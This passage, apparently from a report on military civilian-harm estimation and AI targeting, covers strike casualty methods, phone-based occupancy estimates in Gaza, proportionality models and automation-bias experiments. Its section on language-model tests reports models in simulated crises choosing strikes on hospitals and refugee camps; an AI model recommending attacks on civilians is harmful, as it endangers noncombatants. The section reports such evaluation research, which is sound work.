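The 2017 strike on two snipers in Mosul exposed several gaps in the method. According to the US investigation, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had placed in the building. Bad weather had kept drones from filming the building for two days. Staff did not make even an informal estimate, because Iraqi troops were within 65 metres of the snipers and earlier observation had suggested that few civilians were there. The general who approved the strike did not know that more than 100 people were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. John Emery, a scholar who has written about such estimates, told Defense Daily that the military had been negligent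 in assuming away a likely danger.

A better blast model would not have helped much at Mosul. If staff think a building is nearly empty, halving the error in the blast radius hardly changes their estimate of civilian harm.

### Why assessment from the air gives poor feedback

To calibrate the estimates, the military would need to know how many people each strike hurt. Its usual source is combat assessment, in which staff study what a strike achieved, often from aerial video and images. These show a collapsed roof clearly but rarely show people under it, and they don't show a wounded person dying in hospital the next day.

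Suppose US forces strike 100 buildings and expect no civilian casualties at any of them. Twenty of the strikes harm civilians, but reviewers assessing the strikes from the air detect only five of these. Their records therefore show that 95% of the estimates were correct, when the true figure is 80%. Software trained on these records would learn to repeat the underestimates, and it would score well when tested against the same records.

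Investigators on the ground can correct such errors. Garlasco said that American forces in Afghanistan used investigators until 2015, and that nobody has compared predicted deaths with actual deaths since then. He rejected the argument that this work is too dangerous, because he had done it for the United Nations in hostile territory.

Even the information that exists is hard to bring together. RAND found that each command kept its own spreadsheets. In one case, the damage assessment was on a classified network that the reviewing officials could not use. In another, an official had to fly to a different country to watch the video. A US officer told RAND that he knew data were missing but could not tell how much.

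Cancelled strikes also leave a gap in the data, because when a high estimate leads a commander to call off an attack, nobody finds out how many people it would have hurt. Completed strikes can reveal estimates that were too low, but many that were too high go undetected. Analysts could partly fill this gap by checking only the occupancy estimate, for instance by observing who leaves a building that was not attacked.

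### What machines could improve

Software already does much of the calculation, though trained analysts still supply the inputs. In 2019, a US Air Force document described one program, DCiDE, as mandatory for this analysis, and the Pentagon later built it into a larger imagery tool. A program that draws the hazard area and multiplies the numbers saves time and prevents arithmetic errors, but it doesn't account for anything the method omits.

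Machine perception could improve the inputs to these estimates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that working out how nearby buildings are constructed takes a lot of time and intelligence. Software could estimate height, wall material and use from images and maps, and flag a building whose apparent use conflicts with its label. Live video can reveal a market that has just opened or a queue outside a bakery. Software can also use the video to count people going in and out of a door, but if three enter and one leaves, the analyst learns only that there are two more people inside than before.

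Blast simulation can replace a simple circle around the impact point with a prediction for a particular street, accounting for a wall that shields a courtyard or one that reflects the pressure wave. Neural networks trained on many simulations can approximate the results much faster. How much this improves a casualty estimate depends on what else is uncertain. Suppose a simulation narrows the affected share of a building from 20–30% to 24–26%, but the number of people inside could be anything from 0 to 100. The range of possible casualties then shrinks only from 0–30 to 0–26.

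Software could at least report the range of possible occupancy instead of a single figure. A building that almost certainly holds five people and one that is probably empty but has a 5% chance of sheltering a hundred both have an expected occupancy of five. A commander might accept the expected harm in the first case but want another hour of observation before deciding on the second.

Phone data are the most direct way to improve occupancy estimates. Garlasco said he had worked with an American university on tools that would use aggregated phone data to show when people were in an area the military planned to attack. Unlike an old census, such data can show people's daily movements and whether they have suddenly fled.

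Computer vision and simulation improved a great deal between the 2015 instruction and late 2026, but by then no military had published a comparison of automated casualty predictions with the findings of ground investigations. Maven can now help analysts recognise civilian buildings such as apartment blocks, but recognising a building does not show how many people are inside at a given time.

Militaries may not have time for careful estimates in a larger war. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* points out that most of these procedures come from campaigns against insurgents, and that many would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength. Automation could make some of them workable again, but it could also encourage commanders to skip observation because they already have a computed estimate.

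### Phone-based estimates in Gaza

Israel's campaign in Gaza is the best-known case of estimating occupancy from phone data. In October 2023, the New York Times reported that Israeli officers were using data from more than a million phones to track how many people had left northern Gaza. Abraham's investigation of Lavender described a related method for deciding whether to bomb a house.

According to Abraham's sources, the software estimated how many people had lived in a house before the war from its size and a list of residents. It then reduced that number by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had apparently left. If half had left, it counted five people in a house of ten. In earlier operations, intelligence staff had spent a long time checking who was inside. In this war, the sources said, the army did not watch the houses to see whether the estimates were right. One source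 described bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

A New York Times investigation in December 2024 likewise found that officers often relied on phone use across a wider area, and that the Israeli military routinely failed to review strikes for civilian harm afterwards. The military said it assessed the expected harm of each strike individually, using a variety of methods and intelligence.

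A population estimate for a whole neighbourhood can be correct even when the estimate for every house in it is wrong. Suppose 100 houses have ten residents each. Half of the 1,000 people leave, and the other 500 crowd into the 20 sturdiest houses, 25 to a house. The software assigns five people to each house. Its total of 500 is correct, but 80 houses are empty and the other 20 each hold five times as many people as estimated.

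An attacker who waits for a suspect to come home strikes only occupied houses, so the average number of people inside is 25. The errors in the software's estimates therefore don't average out, although they would if the attacker bombed houses at random. Calibrating the software against the neighbourhood's total population would not reveal this mistake.

Phone activity can also fall when people have not left, because batteries run out during power cuts, masts lose their connection, or families share one working phone. If activity in the same neighbourhood drops by 70% when only half the residents have left, the software assigns three people to a house instead of five, while the occupied houses still hold 25. Small children, who make up a large part of Gaza's population, mostly have no phones, so the method relies on them leaving in the same proportion as adults.

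Phones located in a particular building would be better evidence that people are inside than phone activity across a district. Even so, detecting a phone is stronger evidence that someone is there than detecting no phones is that the building is empty. A cautious system would assign more uncertainty when signals are missing and raise its upper estimate when the network fails.

### Delayed effects

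Some people die from an attack days or months later, far outside the hazard area. A strike on an electrical substation may hurt nobody nearby but stop the pumps that supply clean water, or leave a hospital dependent on a generator with three days of fuel.

Article 51(5)(b) sets no time limit on the expected harm that an attacker must consider. The ICRC includes indirect harm that an attacker can reasonably foresee. Under the narrower view in the US Law of War Manual, commanders need not consider remote harms. But if attacking a power plant would cut electricity to a hospital, they must count the deaths they expect to result soon afterward. CICDE uses almost the same example and calls for a particular effort to estimate such consequences. The disagreement is therefore about how remote an indirect harm must be before an attacker may disregard it.

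The American estimation method accounts for some of these chains. If a strike could release toxic chemicals or flood a valley, specialist agencies model the plume or the water, and analysts add the expected casualties to the total. The method covers lost services less fully. The Joint Chiefs of Staff class civilian transmission lines of any size as no-strike entities. But if analysts cannot prevent damage to a line and nothing else is at risk, the estimate is still low at level 5, and that rule has no step for counting the people who depend on the line.

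Predicting the effects of a power cut requires information that aerial cameras mostly cannot supply, such as which substation feeds which pump, how much fuel the hospital has, and whether repair crews can get through. Engineers can represent these links as a network and simulate what happens when one part fails. The simulation may be quite accurate for the first hours, when the outcome depends mainly on the electrical system. After a few weeks, the outcome depends more on whether people boil their water, whether aid arrives and whether the fighting continues.

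The harm from strikes on power stations can be large and hard to attribute, as it was in Iraq in 1991. Coalition bombing disabled much of the country's electricity supply, and water and sewage treatment failed as a result. *Effect of the Gulf War on Infant and Child Mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio et al., 1992) estimated that about 47,000 more children than usual died in the first eight months of that year. Sanctions, uprisings and mass flight occurred in the same months, so nobody can assign a share of those deaths to the strikes. An attacker planning similar strikes today could still foresee the general result, because it has happened before.

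Estimating harm one strike at a time can miss the harm that several strikes cause together. Suppose a city has five substations and can keep its water running with any three. Destroying one or two causes no shortage, but destroying a third cuts off the water. If staff assess each strike separately against an undamaged grid, they will predict no shortage every time. Software that updates its model of the grid after each strike could warn them before the third. To avoid relying on that warning, planners would have to estimate the harm from all three strikes together.

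## How military advantage is estimated and weighed against harm

An engineer can model which pumps will stop when a substation fails, but an attacker also has to predict how the power cut will affect the enemy. Military advantage is the difference between how the fighting would go with the strike and without it. Suppose analysts think the truck under the tarpaulin has a 60% chance of firing a salvo tonight if nobody attacks it. Destroying it would still leave a 10% chance of a salvo, because another launcher may take its place. On average, the strike would therefore prevent half a salvo.

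After a strike on a rocket crew, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If the night is quiet, the strike may have prevented a salvo, or the crew may never have planned to fire. Investigators therefore cannot count the rockets a strike prevented, though they can at least try to count the civilians it killed.

### Which advantages count

Article 51(5)(b) counts only "concrete and direct" advantage. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Protocol I takes this to mean an advantage that is substantial and relatively close, and excludes gains that are hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long term. Destroying a loaded launcher clearly qualifies, but a hope that repeated bombing will eventually break the enemy's will does not.

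How much of the fighting to include in the assessment is more disputed. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) argues that the rule weighs civilian damage against the gains from individual attacks, such as a destroyed tank, and never against those of the conflict as a whole. It therefore rejects an argument by Israeli experts that civilian damage can be weighed against "the survival of the state". The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* argues that an overall ratio of civilian to combatant deaths cannot establish whether a campaign was proportionate. The ratio omits the military gain, which may be critical enough to make heavy civilian losses lawful or too trivial to justify even small ones.

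A single attack can consist of many strikes, and states such as Australia and Belgium count the advantage of the attack as a whole. The statute of the International Criminal Court also refers to the "overall" advantage. Suppose an enemy division can retreat across three bridges, and each strike on a bridge would kill four civilians. Destroying one or two bridges would barely delay the division, but destroying all three would trap it. If staff assess each strike separately, the first two seem to achieve almost nothing. It makes more sense to weigh all 12 deaths against the advantage of trapping the division. Staff cannot defensibly credit each strike with trapping the division while counting only that strike's four deaths, because they would be counting the same gain three times.

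Another dispute is over how to weigh the safety of the attacker's own soldiers. If bombing a building would spare ten infantrymen from having to storm it, their survival might count as an advantage. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force*, set out three positions on how much risk soldiers should bear. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin put the safety of soldiers first. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer give priority to civilians of any nationality, and David Luban values all lives equally. A programmer who assigned a number to soldiers' safety would have to choose among these positions.

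### Measuring the effect of air strikes in Iraq

*Causal inference with spatio-temporal data* (Papadogeorgou, Imai and colleagues, 2022) is among the most careful studies of what air strikes achieve. It uses declassified US military records from Iraq covering 2,246 air strikes and 68,573 insurgent attacks between February 2007 and July 2008, or about 4.5 strikes and 137 attacks a day.

Simply comparing days with many and few strikes would be misleading, because US forces bombed more when and where insurgents were already attacking. Suppose that strikes have no effect, and that 50 attacks follow each of 100 quiet days and 150 follow each of 100 violent days. Commanders order heavy bombing on 10 of the quiet days and 50 of the violent ones. An average of 133 attacks then follow each heavy bombing day, compared with 86 for the other days. Software trained on these records without correcting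 for existing violence could produce the false estimate that bombing causes attacks.

To correct for this, researchers estimate how likely heavy bombing was on each day and give more weight to the days when it happened despite being unlikely. In the example, each quiet day with heavy bombing counts ten times and each violent one twice. The quiet and violent days then each have a total weight of 100, and the weighted average is 100 attacks, the same as for days without heavy bombing after similar weighting.

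Papadogeorgou and colleagues applied this idea to daily maps of strikes across the country. They estimated the likelihood of each day's pattern from earlier strikes and attacks, aid spending, population, roads and other factors. They then estimated how many attacks would follow if commanders changed their strategy, for example by raising the average from one strike a day to six. The method accounts for the possibility that a strike in one city affects attacks in another, even days later.

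Raising the number of strikes for one or three days made no substantial difference to attacks, but raising it for a week or a month seemed to increase them, especially around Baghdad and on the roads to Mosul. In a modelled month of strikes concentrated on Baghdad, attacks fell there but rose around Mosul. Extra strikes seemed to reduce attacks in Baghdad three days later but increase them seven days later.

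These estimates hold only if the calculated likelihood of the strikes is within a factor of 1.12 of the true one, so a fairly small unmeasured influence on targeting could overturn them. Papadogeorgou and colleagues call for more analysis before anyone draws firm conclusions. *Exhaustive adjustment-set selection and causal effects for distribution-valued outcomes* (2026) also notes that the method requires a correct model of where strikes happen, and that its margin of error can be bounded but not calculated exactly.

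Mukaigawara, Imai and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal Causal Inference with Arbitrary Spillover and Carryover Effects*, extended the work using records from the 2003–11 war. They estimated that increasing strikes from an average of one a day to between two and six, for one to two weeks, led to 7.5 to 26 more small-arms attacks a day. The increase was statistically significant only with at least three strikes a day for nine days or more. About 70% of the increase occurred within ten kilometres of major roads. The two studies share three authors and much of their method, so the later one is not an independent confirmation.

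Mukaigawara and colleagues also tested whether civilian harm explained the increase. At least two people used satellite images to classify each target by type, such as homes or roads. Strikes on homes and other civilian buildings were no more likely to provoke attacks than strikes on military targets. The researchers suggest that insurgents attacked to demonstrate their resolve, not to avenge civilians. This finding contradicts much earlier research, and the type of building hit is a rough measure of how many people a strike hurt.

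### Killing leaders

Militaries often justify a strike on a commander by its effect on the whole organisation. The Iraq data are a poor test of this effect because only about 5% of the strikes, roughly 110, were planned attacks on important individuals. Most of the others supported American troops under attack.

Studies of US drone strikes in Pakistan come closer but disagree. As Papadogeorgou and colleagues recount, Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore concluded that the strikes reduced terrorist violence. Anouk Rigterink used 443 strikes to study 13 armed groups and found mixed effects. Mir and Moore averaged results over half-years and whole districts, which could hide a short rise in violence or attacks that moved elsewhere. Rigterink used monthly totals for each group, which cannot capture one group's response to a strike on another.

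Rigterink compared strikes that killed a leader with strikes that missed. This is a promising way to estimate what would have happened had the leader survived, because whether a missile kills the target commanders have chosen depends partly on luck. But few armed groups lose enough leaders for a precise estimate. The leaders also differ, since a bomb-maker with two trained assistants is easier to replace than a founder who personally holds an alliance together.

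### Predicting the advantage of one strike

These studies estimate the average effects of strategies. Raising the rate from one strike a day to six for two weeks adds 70 strikes. Dividing the total effect of the increase by 70 would give an average per strike that might not match the effect of any one of them. A system estimating the military advantage of one strike would have to predict how a particular enemy would respond to a particular loss, but researchers with thousands of cases cannot confidently say whether bombing increased or reduced attacks overall.

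The studies also do not show that the individual strikes brought no military advantage in the legal sense. An air strike that saves a platoon under fire brings a concrete and direct advantage, even if insurgents attack more often the following week. The increase in attacks is a reason to doubt the strategy.

The effects of an attack are harder to predict the more steps separate them from the explosion. Weapon tests can support an estimate of whether a bomb will destroy a launcher, and intelligence on the enemy's stocks may support an estimate of how long replacing it will take. There is much less evidence for predicting how the launcher's loss will change the campaign. The law's preference for concrete and direct gains therefore gives more weight to the effects that people and machines can predict best.

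A military could test short-term predictions. Software might estimate the probability that rockets will be launched from a district within 24 hours if the military strikes, and the probability if it does not. Staff can check only the prediction for what they actually did. But if clouds sometimes force them to cancel approved strikes, the cancelled cases show roughly what happens without a strike, as long as the clouds do not also affect the enemy's plans. A system trained only on completed strikes would lack this comparison.

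The choice of what to predict also matters. Software that learned to reduce attacks over three days might have recommended more bombing in Baghdad, but with a seven-day goal it might have recommended less.

### When both sides are uncertain

Suppose one strike is certain to kill five civilians. Another has a 90% chance of killing none and a 10% chance of killing fifty, because families may be sheltering in the basement. Both have an expected toll of five in the statistical sense, but other ways of summarising the risk give very different results for the two strikes.

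| Measure of harm | Certain five deaths | 10% chance of fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 5 |
| Most likely outcome | 5 | 0 |
| Worst outcome with at least a 5% chance | 5 | 50 |

Protocol I does not specify which measure to use. It refers to harm an attack "may be expected" to cause, so an attacker cannot ignore foreseeable deaths merely because they are uncertain. Considering only the most likely outcome would mean ignoring the possible deaths of the families in the basement. But the text leaves open whether a 10% chance of fifty deaths is equivalent to five certain deaths, or worse because it risks a catastrophe. If a commander would consider twenty deaths excessive for this target, the riskier strike has a 10% chance of causing excessive harm, while the strike certain to kill five has none.

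Over many strikes, the difference shrinks if the risks are independent. A hundred strikes that each kill five people cause 500 deaths. A hundred of the riskier strikes also cause 500 deaths on average, and the total is usually between about 200 and 800. But if the riskier strikes all depend on the same assumption, such as that families have fled the district, the total could be anywhere from zero to 5,000.

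The duty to take feasible precautions also distinguishes the two cases. If another hour of observation would reveal whether anyone is in the basement, the attacker could strike only when it is empty. The expected toll would fall from five to zero, but the attacker would have to accept the delay and give up one strike in ten. In the other case, watching for longer would not save the five people who are certain to die, although a smaller bomb might.

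Military advantage needs a similar discount. Suppose planners want to kill a commander in a house where four civilians live. There is an 80% chance that the man they are tracking is at home, and a 90% chance that he is the commander. If the bomb always works, the chance of killing the commander is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. There is also an 8% chance of killing another man, who is presumably a civilian, so the expected civilian toll is 4.08. Planners who assume they have found their target will expect four civilian deaths for each commander killed, but the average would be 4.08 ÷ 0.72, or about 5.7. Misidentifying a building can distort the estimates of both advantage and harm even more, because a family home mistaken for a command post offers no advantage and probably holds more civilians than the planners thought.

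The law does not require anyone to multiply these probabilities, but it rules out treating a speculative gain as a concrete one. Discounting a target's value for uncertainty does not make an attack lawful if it fails the doubt rule, however valuable the target would be.

### How far experts disagree about "excessive"

Even with agreed estimates, someone has to decide how many deaths are too many. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether experts make this judgment in similar ways. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 US citizens. They read two wartime scenarios and judged how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

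The researchers checked whether participants responded to relevant facts, resisted biases and agreed with each other. Unlike the ordinary citizens, the academics and officers responded appropriately to relevant facts. But neither group reached what the researchers considered reasonable agreement, and how much they agreed differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans.

Two officers can respond to the right facts and still disagree greatly about how much harm is acceptable. Suppose one would accept two civilian deaths to destroy a radio mast and ten to destroy a headquarters, while the other would accept 20 and 100. Both value the headquarters five times as much as the mast, but the second officer would accept ten times as many deaths for either target.

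In the survey, Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. The institute that reported this and two of the lead researchers are Israeli, and Statman helped draft the Israeli military's ethical code. Survey answers also do not establish how officers behave in war. In a headquarters, lawyers, rules of engagement and colleagues may make officers' decisions more alike, while time pressure and casualties among their own forces may make them vary more.

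*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment with 331 legal experts, likewise found that judgments of proportionality in targeted killings responded to relevant facts. The ability to recognize relevant facts therefore seems fairly robust. But there is no agreed ratio for weighing military gain against civilian lives. Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this ratio a coefficient and says that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

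People draw different lessons from the disagreement. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance, and proposes a virtue-ethics approach to proportionality, which focuses on the character of the person who decides. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, would focus on the process before an attack and the investigation of civilian harm afterwards. A good process can improve the estimates, but officers who follow it could still judge the same forecast differently.

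### What a machine would learn to match

Developers could use expert answers to train a machine to judge whether harm would be excessive. But if half the experts would accept five deaths for a target and half would accept fifty, the average is 27.5, a limit none of them supports. Training on American officers' answers would probably produce a more permissive machine than training on Israeli officers' answers. A high score would only show that the machine predicted the chosen group's answers, which might not be lawful.

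Machines could learn to compare options more reliably than to judge whether harm is excessive. Nearly everyone agrees that five civilian deaths are better than ten if the military result is the same. Such comparisons could help an attacker choose between warheads, or between targets of similar value as Article 57(3) requires, but they don't determine whether the best available option is still excessive.

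### Formal models of the weighing

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, designed a system that would apply targeting law in explicit steps. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Generate the possible attacks, each a combination of target, weapon and method.
2. Remove attacks aimed at protected people or objects.
3. Predict the possible results of each remaining attack and their probabilities.
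4. Score every result for military advantage and for the wellbeing of civilians, then average the scores according to probability.
5. Apply the legal tests, including proportionality and the minimisation of harm, along with the commander's own goals.
6. Rank the attacks that pass by expected advantage.

The proportionality test depends on a coefficient, *p*, which separates excessive harm from acceptable harm. A simple version would permit an attack if:

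expected harm ≤ *p* × expected advantage

The choice of *p* determines how much harm the system would accept for a given advantage. For an advantage scored at 10, it would accept up to five units of harm if *p* were 0.5 and up to 20 if *p* were 2.

The inequality printed in the paper seems to be reversed. It permits an attack when the advantage is no greater than *p* times the civilian score, and the civilian score falls as harm rises. If the score is 0.2 and *p* is 10, an advantage of 1 passes but an advantage of 3 fails, even though the harm is the same. Under the legal rule, a greater advantage can justify more harm. The formula would be easy to correct, but the error shows why lawyers would need to check the mathematics as well as its description.

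Because the model uses averages, if each death adds the same amount to the harm score, five certain deaths count the same as a 10% chance of fifty. The model also counts only results whose probability exceeds a threshold. If developers set that threshold at 15%, the calculation would leave out the fifty deaths.

Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that scoring advantage and harm is harder than comparing the scores. They suggest that developers could write scoring formulas or train software on results that people have rated, or that a commander could supply the scores. They also assume that the system can already recognise lawful targets. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experiment to verify a formal model of this kind. Such an experiment can show that a program applies its rules as intended, but not that its value of *p* is right.

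*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) represents proportionality more directly, by simulating a team of people and AI that has an hour to plan how to suppress an enemy air-defence network without bombing it. The team weighs the military advantage against failures of civilian fibre-optic lines. It initially finds a lawful balance but loses it when uncertainty is high. This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model calculates advantage partly from how much authority people have delegated, and it uses "legal thresholds" for fibre outages that are not in Protocol I. The simulation therefore tests a theory of teamwork more than anyone's ability to judge excessive harm.

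### Tests of language models

Language models can discuss proportionality without a formula, but the best-known recent test mainly measures which targets they choose. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In every crisis, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy and 15 kinds of strike, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

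Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target a fixed casualty value, based on the average death toll of three past incidents. A bridge counted as 5 and a hospital as 210. The last two columns of the table show the average casualty value of the dual-use and civilian strikes each model chose.

| Model | Crises with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per crisis (95% interval) | Dual-use strikes per crisis | Casualty value, turns 1–4 | Casualty value, turns 10–14 |
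|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two thirds | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 17.4 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 16.8 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one sixth | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | 14.8 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models sometimes chose to attack plainly civilian targets, and the casualty values rose as the crises went on. Even LLaMA's civilian strikes were only about 1.4% of the 252 actions possible in a crisis (six countries taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns), but any such recommendation would be alarming in a real headquarters. LLaMA's and Gemini's rates of civilian strikes differed by a statistically significant amount, while GPT-4o's rate was not clearly different from either.

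Choosing to attack a refugee camp is a failure of distinction. The test could not show whether a model would accept excessive incidental harm, because it assigned no casualty value to strikes on military targets and no military advantage value to any target. A model would have scored the same for bombing an airbase beside a crowded school as for bombing one in a desert. The rising casualty values reflect a shift towards other kinds of target, not a willingness to accept more deaths for the same gain.

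Drinkall also cautions that offering so many kinds of strike may have encouraged aggression, and that no humans played the same scenarios for comparison. The three models are old by late 2026, and none was adapted for military use. The results are therefore better evidence that models differ, and that a military should test the one it plans to use, than of how current systems behave.

In another test, which Drinkall describes, Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether they refused. Rivera and colleagues (2024) measured how far models escalated simulated crises. Refusing to bomb a hospital is useful, but most proportionality decisions concern targets that are lawful to attack if the harm is not excessive.

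A proper test of proportionality would keep the target constant and vary only the expected deaths and the advantage, to find how many expected deaths lead a model to reject the strike. Researchers could then check whether that threshold rises with the advantage, whether it changes when the case is reworded, and how it compares with the range of expert answers. The test could also compare five certain deaths with a 10% chance of fifty. A model could do well on all of these checks and still have a threshold that many experts would reject.

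### Consistency and responsibility

The disagreement among experts is the best argument for letting machines do some of the weighing. Suppose three officers would accept at most 5, 15 and 50 civilian deaths for the same target. A strike expected to kill 20 civilians would then go ahead only if the third officer were on duty. A machine could apply the same limit every time, unaffected by anger or exhaustion. Officials would also have to write that limit down, so lawyers could challenge it before a war.

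Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects AI to push the law in this direction because software needs clearer parameters than the law now provides and people will have to turn qualitative judgments into numbers. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, cites Masahiro Kurosaki's view that the law's focus on human decision-makers arose historically and could change.

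But a machine that applies the same limit every time also repeats any error in that limit. If the limit is 50, it approves the strike every time, including when two of the three officers would have refused. A single number also cannot account for facts its designers left out, such as a ceasefire due in an hour. Although the machine can apply *p*, it cannot justify setting *p* at 0.5 rather than 2, a choice that determines how many civilians an army is prepared to kill for a given military gain.

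People therefore have to take responsibility for the choice, either in each attack or when they set the limit. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) considers the most pressing ethical danger to be that commanders will use such systems as a pretext for giving up responsibility. A commander who says the software found the strike proportionate is relying on somebody's value for *p*, perhaps without knowing who chose it. Because experts disagree, whoever set the value could easily have chosen one several times higher or lower.

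Software could make commanders more consistent without setting *p* for them. For example, it could alert a commander who is about to approve a strike after rejecting one with nearly the same estimates a week earlier. The commander would then have to explain whether they had overlooked something or knew of a difference missing from the record.

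## What human review adds to machine output

Officials usually answer worries about machine error by saying that a person checks the output before anyone fires. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, says in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that he is confident a human is in the loop during military strikes. Most of the military AI bills US senators introduced in May and June 2026 also make human judgment the main safeguard, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). None of them fully defines the human control it relies on.

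People can check each target when software only advises them, but an autonomous weapon attacks without that check, so they have to review it before it is used. At the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Jack Shanahan explained that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires two senior reviews, one before design and one before fielding.

### The arithmetic of a second check

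Suppose a target database wrongly lists 1,000 civilian buildings as military. Software checks the entries and misses one wrong entry in ten, which leaves 100. A reviewer who also misses one in ten then checks the same entries. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, about ten wrong entries remain. If the reviewer misses the same 100 entries as the software, the review corrects none of them.

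The share of errors that survive both checks is:

*m* × *r*

Here *m* is the share of errors the machine misses, and *r* is the share of those missed errors that the reviewer also misses. A reviewer's overall record is not enough to calculate *r*. The reviewer in the example might miss 100 wrong entries in all, including 50 that the software also missed. Then *r* is 50%, and 50 wrong entries remain, five times as many as if the two made mistakes independently.

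The machine and the reviewer make the same mistakes when they rely on the same data, such as the outdated database entry for the Minab school. Adding another reviewer who reads the same entry will not help much.

Human review also adds less when the analyst and the classifier rely on the same imagery. A tarpaulin that hides a truck's load from the classifier also hides it from an analyst looking at the same frame.

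Evidence can also look more varied than it is. Airwars illustrates this with a fictional analyst who wants to check an intercepted message but does not speak the dialect, so must trust an automated translation. The suspect's social media posts seem to support the message, but they were also translated automatically, so one weakness in the translation software could distort both.

Finally, a reviewer can make the same mistake as the machine because they see its recommendation before forming a view. Someone who has just read "rocket launcher" may look for launch rails and mistake a load of drainpipe for them. The operators in Kabul similarly misread water containers because they expected a bomb.

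### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how far people let a machine change their minds in a military task. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries and taught them to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

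In most rounds, people gave an answer, received advice and could then change their minds. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers also chose at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. That probably understates how often they switched when the advice contradicted them, because it sometimes agreed with their first answer. With AI advice, the estimated switching rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make reviewers more likely to switch than none. But switching is not always a mistake, so these rates measure the influence of advice more than automation bias.

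Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured the mistakes directly in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

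| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice when they received it, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, the estimates suggest that cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to defer to the machine when it was wrong. Military training may be the reason, but the comparison cannot establish that because the civilians took the test three years earlier and came from nine countries, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Cadets are also not experienced targeting officers.

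The last row is harder to interpret because it may overstate how often people rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and the row seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with someone who was already right. Keeping a correct answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. This would weaken the row as evidence for their conclusion that algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a machine, was far more common than automation bias.

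The civilian results still suggest that people resisted correction. The advice was correct in about half of the 1,592 civilian rounds, but people changed their answers in only about 80 of those roughly 800 rounds. They had got only 52% of the practice rounds right, so their first answers were probably wrong in many more than 80.

These results change the earlier arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer would be wrong 10% of the time working alone, and gives way to wrong advice as often as the cadets did. The reviewer would then miss about 18% of the machine's mistakes, or 28% if they gave way as often as the civilians did. If the machine is wrong in one case in ten, both would be wrong in about 1.8 or 2.8 cases in a hundred, compared with one in a hundred if the reviewer ignored the advice.

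A real reviewer could do worse than the participants in these experiments, because the advice they received was wrong half the time, and a reviewer whose software is nearly always right has less reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore lower *m* while raising *r*.

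A machine's reputation also affects how people respond to its advice. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The two advisers were wrong equally often in this experiment, though trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible in ordinary life.

People have died both when operators relied on mistaken machine output and when they rejected correct output. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot air-defence system, along with a practice of relying on its automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

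The danger of a reviewer rejecting correct advice depends on the advice. Rejecting a correct recommendation to attack lets a lawful target escape, but rejecting a correct warning that a target is civilian may lead to civilian deaths.

### How much time reviewers have

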